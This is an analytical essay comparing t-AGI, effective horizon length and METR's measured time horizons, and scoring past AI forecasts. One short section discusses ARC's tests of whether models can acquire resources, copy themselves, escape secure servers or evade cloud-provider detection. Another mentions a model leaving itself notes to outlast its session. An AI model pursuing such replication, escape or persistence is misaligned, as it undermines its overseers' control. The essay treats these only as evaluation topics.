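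The comparison is with experts because most people have almost no experience of most tasks. Ngo says that beating "most humans" at chess or programming isn't really well defined and wouldn't be very relevant. He doubts that the exact standard for an expert matters much. Ng's rule could refer to a typical person because nearly everyone has practice at the kinds of judgement he lists, such as judging whether a car is about to hit someone.

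Ngo adds a second parameter, the number of people, to describe systems that surpass any individual. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

A reader objected that eight billion people can't practically collaborate on one task for a year. Nobody could directly compare a system with such a group, but the test can still rule systems out. A coordinated humanity could do at least as much research in a year as the world's scientists already do without trying to act as one team, so a system that did less than those scientists would fail.

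Ngo also expects that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human at tasks that take time t. If t is one minute, the first system to beat experts who have 100 minutes would greatly surpass everyone at one-minute tasks. The definition alone doesn't guarantee this, because it allows the system to lose on nearly half of all tasks, and extra time helps people much more with some tasks than others. Someone who can't recall the capital of a country in one second may not recall it in 100 seconds either.

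### Why order abilities by time?

Ngo thinks it is very difficult to stay coherent over a long time, so that later work still fits earlier decisions and serves the original goal. His evidence is that people still struggle with this, even though he assumes evolution selected strongly for it.

A reader doubted that our ancestors needed to be coherent for more than a day. Another replied that they had to plan many months ahead to decide where to live, where to hunt and how to raise children. The first reader granted that evolution had favoured some kinds of coherence, such as stable attachments and long-term memory, but thought that planning and reasoning about abstract, complex tasks was a different ability that had been evolving for only about 50,000 years. If so, people may find month-long expert work hard because evolution had little time to improve them at it, and their difficulties would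 tell us little about how hard it is to build a machine that can do it.

This weakens Ngo's argument from evolution, but he has another that doesn't depend on human history. The longer a language model works on a task, the further it gets from situations like those in its training. If it makes a small mistake early in a long program and builds on it, after an hour the program may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

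That was a good reason to expect models that had learned mainly by imitating text to struggle. It applies less to models that are also trained on their own long attempts, because they have practised dealing with the consequences of their mistakes. This practice is expensive to collect, and Ngo also cites Cotra on the cost of training for long tasks. He also mentions that current model designs might be bad at long tasks, but puts little weight on this because he expects researchers to find fixes.

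One reader observed that the framework assumes time is a better predictor of what neural networks can do than any other measure. That assumption could fail if some short tasks depend on a human ability that is very hard to reproduce. The reader thought it 60 to 80 per cent likely that the framework avoids this problem, because deep learning has proved good at reproducing many kinds of thinking.

### Fast answers that take months to prepare

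Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once helped design an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. He spent a month or two working out how best to think about it and built a large set of concepts specific to that device. If someone then suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad consequences, even if the question had never come up.

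He answered in a second, but in the discussion under *Clarifying and predicting AGI* he argues that the important ability is the one he used in the months before. He makes the same point about the physicist Edward Witten, who could instantly answer questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time. On a simple reading of Ngo's definition, these are all one-second tasks, yet systems that Ngo counted as 1-second AGIs would fail them badly.

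Byrnes suggested an amendment in which the human starts out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet. He preferred to rank tasks another way, adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Newport asks how many months it would take to train a smart recent graduate to do a task. For language models, Byrnes would replace the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet.

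Ngo replied that a graduate with no training could do many things that the AI of 2023 could not, such as play a long video game to the end or spend a month planning an event. All of these would count as easy under Newport's question. He thought his own framework already covered the lidar case, because a month of original research on a new sensor is a one-month task and requires a 1-month AGI. He also thought it was unfair to test an AI only on the particular questions that one expert had spent months studying, and that even on lidar in general GPT-4 would probably know things that the expert didn't.

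Byrnes then tried to remove the unfair selection by suggesting that Witten pose a question about string theory that no AI could answer, and then answer it himself. Ngo responded that an AI could also pose a question that no human could answer in one second, such as a complicated sum. Byrnes considered this cheating, since the human would fail only for lack of time, whereas GPT-4 would probably still fail Witten's question after a thousand years. But Ngo saw limiting only the humans' time as the whole point of the framework.

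Ngo's answer makes the definition workable if we can decide which preparation to count. The years of practice behind a chess grandmaster's instant move don't count, because the definition compares AI with experts, but Ngo counts the two months of study behind the lidar engineer's instant answer as part of the task. The difference seems to be that many people study chess and almost nobody had studied this sensor. Much ordinary work falls in between. An employee who answers a question about her company's software in a second may draw on a year of working with it, and it is unclear from the definition whether this is a one-second task or a one-year task.

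Sutskever's rule avoids this problem because it leaves out learning. The engineer's months of study changed the connections in his brain, and a network with suitable connections could presumably answer just as fast. Byrnes's question is how an AI would get those connections. He thinks a language model can do things with what it learned in training that it can't do with information in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. He says no amount of text in the window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. On this view, a model that reads about a new device for a month doesn't come to understand it as an engineer would.

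This led Byrnes to a different objection, that two tasks of equal length can differ enormously in difficulty for AI. He thought AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but that language models would never do a month of original lidar research without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that one-month tasks won't all become possible at once, but he expected them to arrive closer together than people would expect without his framework. He also disputed the book example, arguing that AI would soon write passable summaries but would take much longer to beat an expert who had spent a month on the book, because the expert would explore the same kind of rich network of new ideas that Byrnes had built for his sensor.

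Byrnes has the stronger case here. Ngo can defend the example only by requiring a better summary, and someone who needs just a passable one will be able to get it from an AI long before a 1-month AGI exists. Byrnes's general point also fits the wide variation that Kwa and colleagues later found among tasks of equal length. His claim that language models can't do original research is a separate prediction, and the definition of t-AGI doesn't depend on it.

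### Uneven systems

Another reader asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. The definition requires a t-AGI to beat experts only at "most" tasks, so such a system can still be given a single grade. Each task has a longest time that experts can have and still lose to the system. If the tasks stay the same for every t, the system's grade is the median of these times.

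Suppose there are only five tasks, and a system can beat experts who have up to one second on the first, one minute on the second, one hour on the third, one day on the fourth and one month on the fifth. The median is one hour, so it is a 1-hour AGI. It would still be a 1-hour AGI if it improved at its best task until it beat experts who have a year, or if it could no longer do its weakest task at all.

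Unevenness makes the grade less informative, though the definition is still coherent. A system that wins at one hour on all five tasks is also a 1-hour AGI, but it could assist a little in every profession, while the uneven system might already do month-long work in one. Someone who wants to know whether AI can automate a particular job needs the time for that job's tasks, which may be far from the median.

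### Skills that take years to learn

Ngo's claim that a 1-year AGI could do basically everything also drew an objection from a reader. It takes people more than a year to learn higher mathematics from scratch, to program very well or to become a surgeon. The reader argued that if AI could do every existing profession but couldn't learn new ones, people would still have a place in the economy, because new professions will keep appearing.

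The definition of a t-AGI partly accounts for skills that take people years to learn. A 1-year AGI has to beat most experts at most things they can do in a year, which would include getting started in an unfamiliar field. It might well learn faster than a person and need less than a year to reach a level of skill that takes a surgeon ten years.

But the definition doesn't require the system to keep what it has learned after the year ends. A surgeon's fifth year of training builds on the first four. A system that outperformed every student in any single year, but then started again from nothing, would never become a surgeon unless it could finish the training within a year. Ngo's argument about splitting long projects doesn't answer this objection, because one surgeon needs all the skills at once, and five people with one year of training each can't replace a surgeon with five years. The objection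 therefore succeeds against "basically everything", although it would matter little for systems that learn quickly or can carry their knowledge forward.

### Which tasks count?

"Most cognitive tasks" has a clear meaning only if there is a list of tasks to count, and Ngo gives examples but no list. Suppose we divide legal work into a thousand tasks and medicine into ten. A system that is good at law and bad at medicine then does well on most tasks. If we divided medicine much more finely, the same system would do badly on most of them. We could weight tasks by the hours people spend on them or by what employers pay for them, but each choice could give the same system a different t.

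One reader suggested a clear procedure for drawing task descriptions from a language model. Different researchers could then use the same sample, but it would reflect the model's training text, which covers some kinds of work much more than others. Without some rule for choosing tasks, t-AGI is only a rough description and can't be used to measure a system, because two people can agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about its grade.

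A fixed list would also be a problem because AI systems are very good at learning to pass any particular test. Another reader proposed training a system only on data from before the test questions existed. That could work for exams but would help less with the month-long tasks. Whether a startup succeeds depends on its product, its market and its timing, so an AI could make better decisions than a human founder and still fail because it started a year later.

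## What did t-AGI predict, and how did the predictions fare?

Ngo thought the value of his framework was "ultimately an empirical matter". In spring 2023 he used it to describe how capable AI systems were, to guess how fast t would grow, and to help him predict a list of things neural networks would do by the end of 2025. He said it had already helped him describe the previous two years of progress, but admitted that readers had reason to discount this, since he wouldn't have shared the framework if it hadn't helped.

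### Where AI stood in 2023

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo wrote that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. In a comment on the post, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years, starting from 1 second.

These statements are only roughly consistent. An hour is about 3.6 orders of magnitude longer than a second, so at Ngo's rate a 1-second AGI would take 5.3 years to become a 1-hour AGI, which would be in the second half of 2028. Starting from 1 minute, it would take 2.7 years, until around the beginning of 2026, which is much closer to "a couple of years". Treating the systems of 2023 as nearly 1-minute AGIs rather than 1-second AGIs therefore makes every later date up to 2.7 years earlier.

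It is hard to say whether 1-hour AGI arrived on time, because a system has to beat experts at most hour-long tasks, and Ngo gave only examples of these, such as exams, legal opinions, therapy and online errands. In January 2026, some months after Ngo's date, Cotra still listed complex personal logistics among the things that AI would probably learn to do by the end of that year, so AI seems to have still been unreliable in at least one kind of hour-long work.

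### Steady or accelerating growth

Ngo gave his rate of 1.5 years per order of magnitude when Kokotajlo asked how long it would take for AI to pursue goals coherently over several days. He called his answer "very haphazard". He counted a day as 10,000 seconds, four orders of magnitude above 1 second, and concluded that coherence over multiple days was six or seven years away. He added that a more careful study could persuade him to double or halve the 1.5 years.

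Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He replied with a table comparing the two views, with t in seconds. He filled in both columns himself and put a question mark in the heading of Ngo's column, so its figures are his reading of Ngo's rule.

| Year | Ngo's view, according to Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
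| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds (8 minutes) | Infinite (singularity) |
| 2028 | 2,500 seconds (42 minutes) | |
| 2029 | 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | |
| 2030 | 50,000 seconds (14 hours) | |
| 2031 | 250,000 seconds (69 hours) | |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 seconds (278 hours) | |

Ngo's column grows four- or fivefold a year. Kokotajlo's grows threefold in the first year, nearly sevenfold in the second and twentyfold in the third, so its doubling time falls from 7.6 months to 4.4 and then to 2.8. The "singularity" comes next, when AI improves itself so quickly that t no longer has a meaningful limit.

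He gave two reasons for the acceleration. First, an AI that has become really good at all 2,000-second tasks should generalise to much longer ones with only a bit more scaling and tuning. Second, such an AI could automate large parts of AI research. Research would then go faster, and AI would reach 10,000-second tasks in less than a year, which would speed up research again.

One reader had trouble imagining how an AI limited to 33-minute tasks could lead to a singularity. Kokotajlo explained that his numbers mean an AI can do pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks up to that length, including any that a smart, hardworking expert could do in the time. They don't refer to the longest single task it can do. This makes his forecast easier to understand, but his standard is stricter than Ngo's, which requires success at only most tasks, so the two columns may describe different quantities.

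The dispute was also hard to test while it still mattered. The guesses for 2025 differed by a factor of four, and nobody could measure t precisely enough to tell 25 seconds from 100. Kokotajlo said that the two views don't diverge strongly until it is "pretty much too late". He thought Ngo would use the measurements to estimate a growth rate and assume it continued for years, while he would use the same measurements to look for signs that automation was speeding up AI research.

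Other forecasters disagreed even more widely. In a 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years until AI could automate 99 per cent of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Cotra gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. Kokotajlo's answer matches the 2027 date in his table.

Kokotajlo later moved that date back. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives his median forecast for the full automation of coding as 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. He therefore no longer expected runaway growth as early as 2027, though this is a change in his forecast rather than an observed failure.

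### Ngo's rate and METR's doubling times

Ngo's rate is easier to compare with measurements as a doubling time. If t grows tenfold every 18 months, it doubles every 18 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 5.4 months, or about 165 days.

Kwa and colleagues found that METR's measured horizon had a doubling time of about seven months (207 days) from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are around four months, including one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

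| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's guess for t, 2023 | 5.4 months | 18 months | 4.6-fold |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 months | 23 months | 3.4-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 14 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 10 months | 17-fold |
| Later readings | About 4 months | 13 months | 8-fold |

Ngo's guess lies between METR's long-run rate and its more recent ones. The fairest comparison is with the period since 2023, which he was forecasting. In that period the horizon grew somewhat faster than he expected t to grow. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the recent rates in the table may be slightly too fast.

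This was a good guess for someone with no measurements, but it left a lot of room for error. Doubling or halving the 1.5 years gives doubling times from 2.7 to 10.8 months, and every rate in the table falls inside that range. Two years later, forecasters with METR's data were giving similar figures. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who expected a doubling time of about 170 days on METR's tasks over the next two years or so.

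The faster growth since 2024 fits Kokotajlo's view better than Ngo's, but doesn't settle the dispute. Growth could have switched once from a slower steady rate to a faster one, whereas Kokotajlo expected it to keep accelerating. His table has t growing twentyfold between 2025 and 2026, which requires a doubling time of 2.8 months, so a doubling time of about four months is too slow.

None of this shows whether Ngo was right about the level of t, because a growth rate doesn't depend on where t started. At his rate, t doubles every 5.4 months and grows about 68-fold in 2.75 years. A system that began at 1 second would reach just over a minute, and one that began at 1 minute would reach just over an hour. The same METR measurements would agree equally well with either.

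METR's data can't supply the starting point, because METR measures horizons mostly on software tasks, whereas t covers most cognitive work. The two could grow at the same rate and remain far apart, or one could grow faster than the other.

### The forecasts for the end of 2025

Ngo listed ten things that he thought neural networks would do by the end of 2025, and gave each a probability above 50 per cent. As a reader pointed out, this is different from giving a 50 per cent chance that all ten would happen. If his probabilities were only slightly above 50 per cent, we would expect him to get four or five wrong. He expected most of them within about two years but allowed 2.75 because other people might judge them by different standards.

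Ngo said the listed predictions were mostly intuitions, so they test his judgement more than the framework. They also don't follow from his growth rate. He expected AI to beat anyone at any ten-minute computer task by the end of 2025, which implies a t of about 600 seconds for office work, but his column in Kokotajlo's table has 25 seconds for that year.

These are rough verdicts on six of the ten, and on two of the areas where Ngo expected the best humans to stay ahead.

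| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI does better than most peer reviewers | Probably right about finding errors, doubtful about judging papers |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Plausible for simple apps |
| AI beats any human at any ten-minute computer task | Almost certainly wrong |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Doubtful |
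| AI passes the 2023 autonomous replication tests | Open |
| AI has human-level situational awareness | Open |
| People stay ahead at pursuing plans over several days | Right |
| People stay ahead at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems | Probably right, but not for long |

Taylor scored a dozen predictions that other forecasters made about 2025, but not Ngo's list. Most of them overestimated AI, and the only one Taylor marked simply "correct" came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress.

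### Peer review

Jacob Pfau turned the peer-review prediction into a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, titled *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*. The standard was the median reviewer at a recent ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In January 2026 Pfau would ask Ngo whether readers preferred AI reviews when they didn't know who had written them, and whether AI was better at spotting important errors. If Ngo said yes to only one, the market would resolve at 50 per cent. At one point traders put the chance at 73 per cent.

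Several traders thought the standard was low. Pfau skimmed reviews of papers that ICLR rejected in 2024 and estimated that more than 10 per cent of the reviews made no substantial comment. Another trader replied that much of the value of peer review comes from catching serious hidden flaws in a few papers. A bomb detector that always reports "no bomb" is almost always right, but it misses every bomb. Pfau agreed that catching such flaws might be the more important question, but thought Ngo's words referred to ordinary reviewers and papers.

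*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial that ran between August and November 2025. AAAI-26, another major AI conference, provided one AI review for each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. Authors and committee members then rated both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, and their largest lead was 0.67 points for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

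This covers both of Pfau's questions, but the respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and they chose whether to answer. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. Biswas and colleagues found that simply asking an ordinary language model for reviews didn't produce good ones.

AI did worse at judging whether a paper deserved acceptance. *ReviewerToo* (2025) tested an AI reviewer on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions. The AI predicted the conference's decision correctly for 81.8 per cent of them, compared with 83.9 per cent for the average human reviewer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap among 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews. For a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human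 score ranked the accepted one higher about 82 per cent of the time, and the average AI score did so about 71 per cent of the time.

Both comparisons favour people somewhat, because the conferences based their decisions partly on human scores. In the second, most papers probably also had more human reviews than AI ones, which would make the human average more reliable. But another weakness of AI reviewers doesn't depend on the decisions. They raised their scores by 0.45 points on average when Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and an author could easily exploit this.

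Ngo was probably right by Pfau's criteria. The AI reviews at AAAI were better than typical human ones at finding errors, and readers found them more useful on most measures. But if "better" includes deciding which papers to accept, the evidence from 2025 slightly favours the human reviewers.

### Apps, office work and films

The prediction about apps is difficult to score because it covers both writing and distributing them. A skilled programmer can build a simple app within 110 minutes, the measured horizon of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so AI could plausibly do the same by December. Publishing an app involves other work, such as setting up accounts and meeting a store's rules, and METR's software tasks provide little evidence about that work.

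The ten-minute prediction fails because of the word "any". If success falls with task length along METR's usual S-shaped curve, o3's 50 and 80 per cent horizons imply that it would complete about 86 to 92 per cent of ten-minute software tasks. Later models in 2025 did better, but Ngo's prediction allows no failures, and it requires the AI to beat every human as well as finish the task. Office work also includes many things that METR's tasks don't, such as using unfamiliar websites and working with images.

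Reviewing a paper and developing an app are both 1-day tasks on Ngo's scale, and AI came close to doing them well while it still failed at some ten-minute tasks. This is a problem for the framework as well as the prediction. Ngo never claimed that all tasks of one length would become possible together, but the more often AI manages longer tasks before shorter ones, the less useful a task's length is for predicting when AI will be able to do it.

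Ngo first predicted 20-minute films, then reduced that to 5 minutes, although he kept changing his mind after seeing new AI videos. In January 2026 Cotra listed short-form video generation among the abilities she expected AI to have by the end of the year, which suggests that it wasn't yet reliable. Whether the prediction held also depends on how much a person may help, because someone who generates many short clips, picks the best and edits them together can make a coherent film long before a model can make one from a single request.

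### Replication and situational awareness

The autonomous replication tests come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which checked before GPT-4's release whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. Ngo specified the version in use in 2023, and newer tests may be harder or easier, so a fair score requires running the 2023 tasks on a model from late 2025. He also predicted that models would still be unable to escape from secure servers, or to avoid detection if cloud providers looked for them, so passing the tests wouldn't mean that a model could escape in practice.

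Ngo used "situational awareness" to mean that a model understands that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world. A model that says it is a neural network may only be repeating what it learned in training. Stronger evidence would be the model using this knowledge without a reminder, for example by leaving itself notes because it expects to lose its memory when a session ends. The term "human-level" would still be hard to apply, because that would require a comparable test of how well people understand their own situation, and Ngo didn't propose one.

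### Where people stayed ahead

Ngo expected the best humans to remain better at pursuing a plan robustly over multiple days. Even if horizons had doubled every four months from o3's 110 minutes, they would have reached only about seven hours by December 2025, at a 50% success rate. People were therefore still well ahead on plans lasting several days.

Kokotajlo predicted in 2023 that AI would catch up on nearly everything in this category by the end of 2027, with manual labour perhaps taking another year or two. Ngo's growth rate implied that AI would catch up on plans over several days in 2029 or 2030. Early evidence from 2026 favours Kokotajlo's date. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March this seemed clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

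Ngo also expected people to remain better than neural networks at making scientific breakthroughs, including proving new theorems, although he thought the networks would have proved at least one. Some forecasters expected much more. Taylor records a prediction from 2024 that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025, but none did. These are a handful of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

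In January 2026 Cotra still thought AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-year AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems, and she decided that her prediction had failed. When she looked more closely, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

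## How do the two earlier ideas differ from a measured time horizon?

Cotra and Ngo arrived at their durations by argument. METR calculates its time horizon from test results, so the number depends on the tasks in the test, the people who set the human times, and the curve METR fits to the results.

### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a second or two to 30 hours. In one that takes about 56 minutes, people work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. A program scores every task, so no one has to judge the answers.

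The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who made over 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Next, they ran each AI agent about eight times on every task. An agent is a model with software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, the agent has to reach a threshold based on human performance to succeed.

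Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results, which we can write as:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and b are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (t / h)^b equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and about a tenth if b is 0.6.

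The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon can't be estimated independently of the rest of the curve. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because those successes flatten the whole curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most of the reasonable alternative fits gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, and often longer 80% horizons. The author considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of fit.

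*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines an AI's 50% horizon as the human completion time at which its average success rate on tasks from a given distribution is 50 per cent. A different distribution can therefore give the same AI a different horizon. In April 2026, for example, METR reported that agents could complete some weeks-long coding tasks in MirrorCode, a new benchmark, including rewriting a 16,000-line program.

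### The three quantities compared

| | Effective horizon length | t-AGI | Measured time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the property | A training problem | A whole AI system | An AI agent on a particular set of tasks |
| What the time refers to | The experience a model must process before one can tell whether a small change to it helps | How long human experts may work | How long successful people took |
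| Breadth of tasks | One training problem, narrow or broad | Most cognitive tasks | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Standard of success | Telling a helpful change from a harmful one with a given confidence | Beating most experts on most tasks | Passing an automatic test with a stated probability, usually 50% |
| Can anyone observe it? | In principle, with careful experiments during training | Only roughly, without an agreed list of tasks | Yes, with wide margins of error |
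| What it is for | Estimating training compute | Describing how capable a general system is | Tracking progress from one model to the next |

A longer measured horizon or a larger t means a more capable system, whereas a longer effective horizon length means training takes more compute, without making the finished model more capable.

The quantities also differ at the extreme. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could succeed at least half the time on every task human experts can do would have an infinite 50% horizon. The effective horizon length of its training would still have to be finite, because training with an infinite one would be impossible.

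A measured horizon makes sense only if success falls as tasks get longer, and on some sets of tasks it barely falls. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant work. Researchers could still test for t-AGI on such tasks, because the test only requires comparing the AI's work with that of experts who had a time limit.

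A series of short problems doesn't count as one long task, either for measured horizons or for effective horizon lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. In Cotra's terms, the same work would give a model a thousand data points of about an hour each, provided the model got feedback after every problem.

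### Claude Opus 4.5 on each scale

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The interval is wide partly because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

METR had earlier tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its older set of tasks, where the model's 50% horizon was 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon (173 minutes) but a longer 80% horizon (32 minutes), so which model has the longer horizon depends on the success rate chosen.

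A curve through both of Opus 4.5's older figures gives it about a 71 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task, 43 per cent on an eight-hour task and 28 per cent on a 24-hour task. The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with no sudden cutoff.

A horizon of 320 minutes is not enough to call Opus 4.5 a 5-hour AGI, partly because a 5-hour AGI would have to do well on a much wider range of work than was tested. *Time Horizon 1.1* used 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering tasks and 66 software actions that take less than a minute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In follow-up work, METR found that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon on those tasks would be 3 to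 8 minutes.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored them for "messiness" from 0 to 16, with points for features such as a changing environment or a mistake that can't be undone. The tasks averaged 3.2, and they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. Much of what Ngo lists as 1-day work, such as negotiating a business deal, is messy in this sense.

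The model also fails about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, and running it again would often not help. METR says that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. When an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

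A system that fails half the tasks could still be a t-AGI, because experts given the same time fail too. METR used people to set the length of each task, but didn't test whether the AI did better than an expert limited to that time.

Judging by METR's data, such a contest might be close on software tasks. Human times were roughly log-normally distributed, which puts their geometric mean near the median, so about half of the people who finished a five-hour task would have needed more than five hours. With a five-hour limit, at most about half of people would succeed, about the same as an AI with a five-hour horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon for the people they had timed, and it was only about 1.5 hours. They think this is artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and start another task.

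The choice of expert could also change the result. When METR gave contractors a few issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. Opus 4.5 could therefore do well against a contractor and badly against a maintainer on the same job.

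So we can't infer the model's t from its 320-minute time horizon, even for software alone. Kwa and colleagues draw the same distinction in their forecast, which is about AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks, not 1-month AGI.

The result doesn't reveal an effective horizon length either, because METR tests the finished model. Suppose two developers each train a model of the same size on the same number of data points, but one developer's data points last a second and the other's last an hour. By Cotra's formula, the second developer needs 3,600 times as much compute. If both models then pass the same tasks, METR will give them the same time horizon despite the difference in training.

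The measured horizon can also grow while the effective horizon length stays the same. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both learned by predicting the next token. GPT-2 completed 40 per cent of METR's shortest tasks, and the model that METR used in place of GPT-3 completed 65 per cent. The later model had far more parameters and training data, but each data point was still a single token.

### Do METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor?

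In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander observes that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, are moving through tasks that take hours, and are close to doing tasks that take a day. Since AGI hasn't arrived, he concludes that the version of Cotra's estimate with a horizon of seconds must be wrong.

Under Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, a large enough model could become transformative even if its training problem has an effective horizon length of only 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds. That range describes training and doesn't limit how long a task the finished model can do. A transformative model would have to manage long projects, so the hypothesis implies that training with short horizons can eventually produce that ability. Alexander, however, treats the hypothesis roughly as if AGI only had to do tasks lasting a few seconds, describing Cotra's versions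 as the compute AGI would need if it required "a planning horizon of seconds, weeks, or years".

Success at hour-long tasks therefore counts in favour of the hypothesis if the model trained mostly on short problems. The AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that training was perhaps 90 per cent next-token prediction, 9 per cent simple coding problems and short essays, and 1 per cent everything else. Suppose these are shares of the data points, that a token lasts a third of a second, that a coding problem or essay lasts ten minutes, and that everything else lasts a full eight-hour working day. The average horizon is then:

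0.9 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 600 + 0.01 × 28,800 ≈ 340 seconds

This average is within Cotra's short range, even though one data point in a hundred lasts all day. The durations are invented and the percentages are rough guesses, but a model could clearly have a short average horizon in training and a measured time horizon of several hours.

But training on longer tasks may have contributed to the recent gains. Kwa and colleagues suggest that horizons may have grown faster since 2024 because developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row. Models may have needed a great deal of this training, as Cotra expected, or only a small amount after pretraining, as Kokotajlo expected. To tell which, we would need to know how much of the total compute went into long attempts, which METR's results don't include.

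Hour-long software tasks also provide only limited evidence about either view. METR designed its tasks to need little background beyond the instructions, so they barely test the efficient learning that Cotra thought would require long horizons. A short horizon might therefore be enough for METR's tasks but too short for transformative AI.

Alexander makes the same substitution when he cites the AI Futures Project's guess that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. He concludes that, if this is right, Cotra's horizons of seconds, hours and years were all wrong by at least a factor of ten. But the guess is about how long the tasks are that AI has to complete, while Cotra's figures are about how long training takes to give informative feedback. An AI that could do month-long projects might have learned to do so from feedback every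 few minutes.

### Has anyone used enough compute to test it?

Alexander's conclusion could still be right for a different reason. If developers had already used much more compute than the short-horizon hypothesis requires, without getting transformative AI, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Cotra's median estimate of the compute required under the hypothesis is 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

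We can make a rough check using the compute estimates for two earlier models and the yearly growth rates Alexander reports, which are 3.6-fold for physical compute and threefold for algorithms. From mid-2020 to October 2026, the algorithmic gain would be about 1,000-fold. All the figures after the second column come from this arithmetic and don't describe any actual training run.

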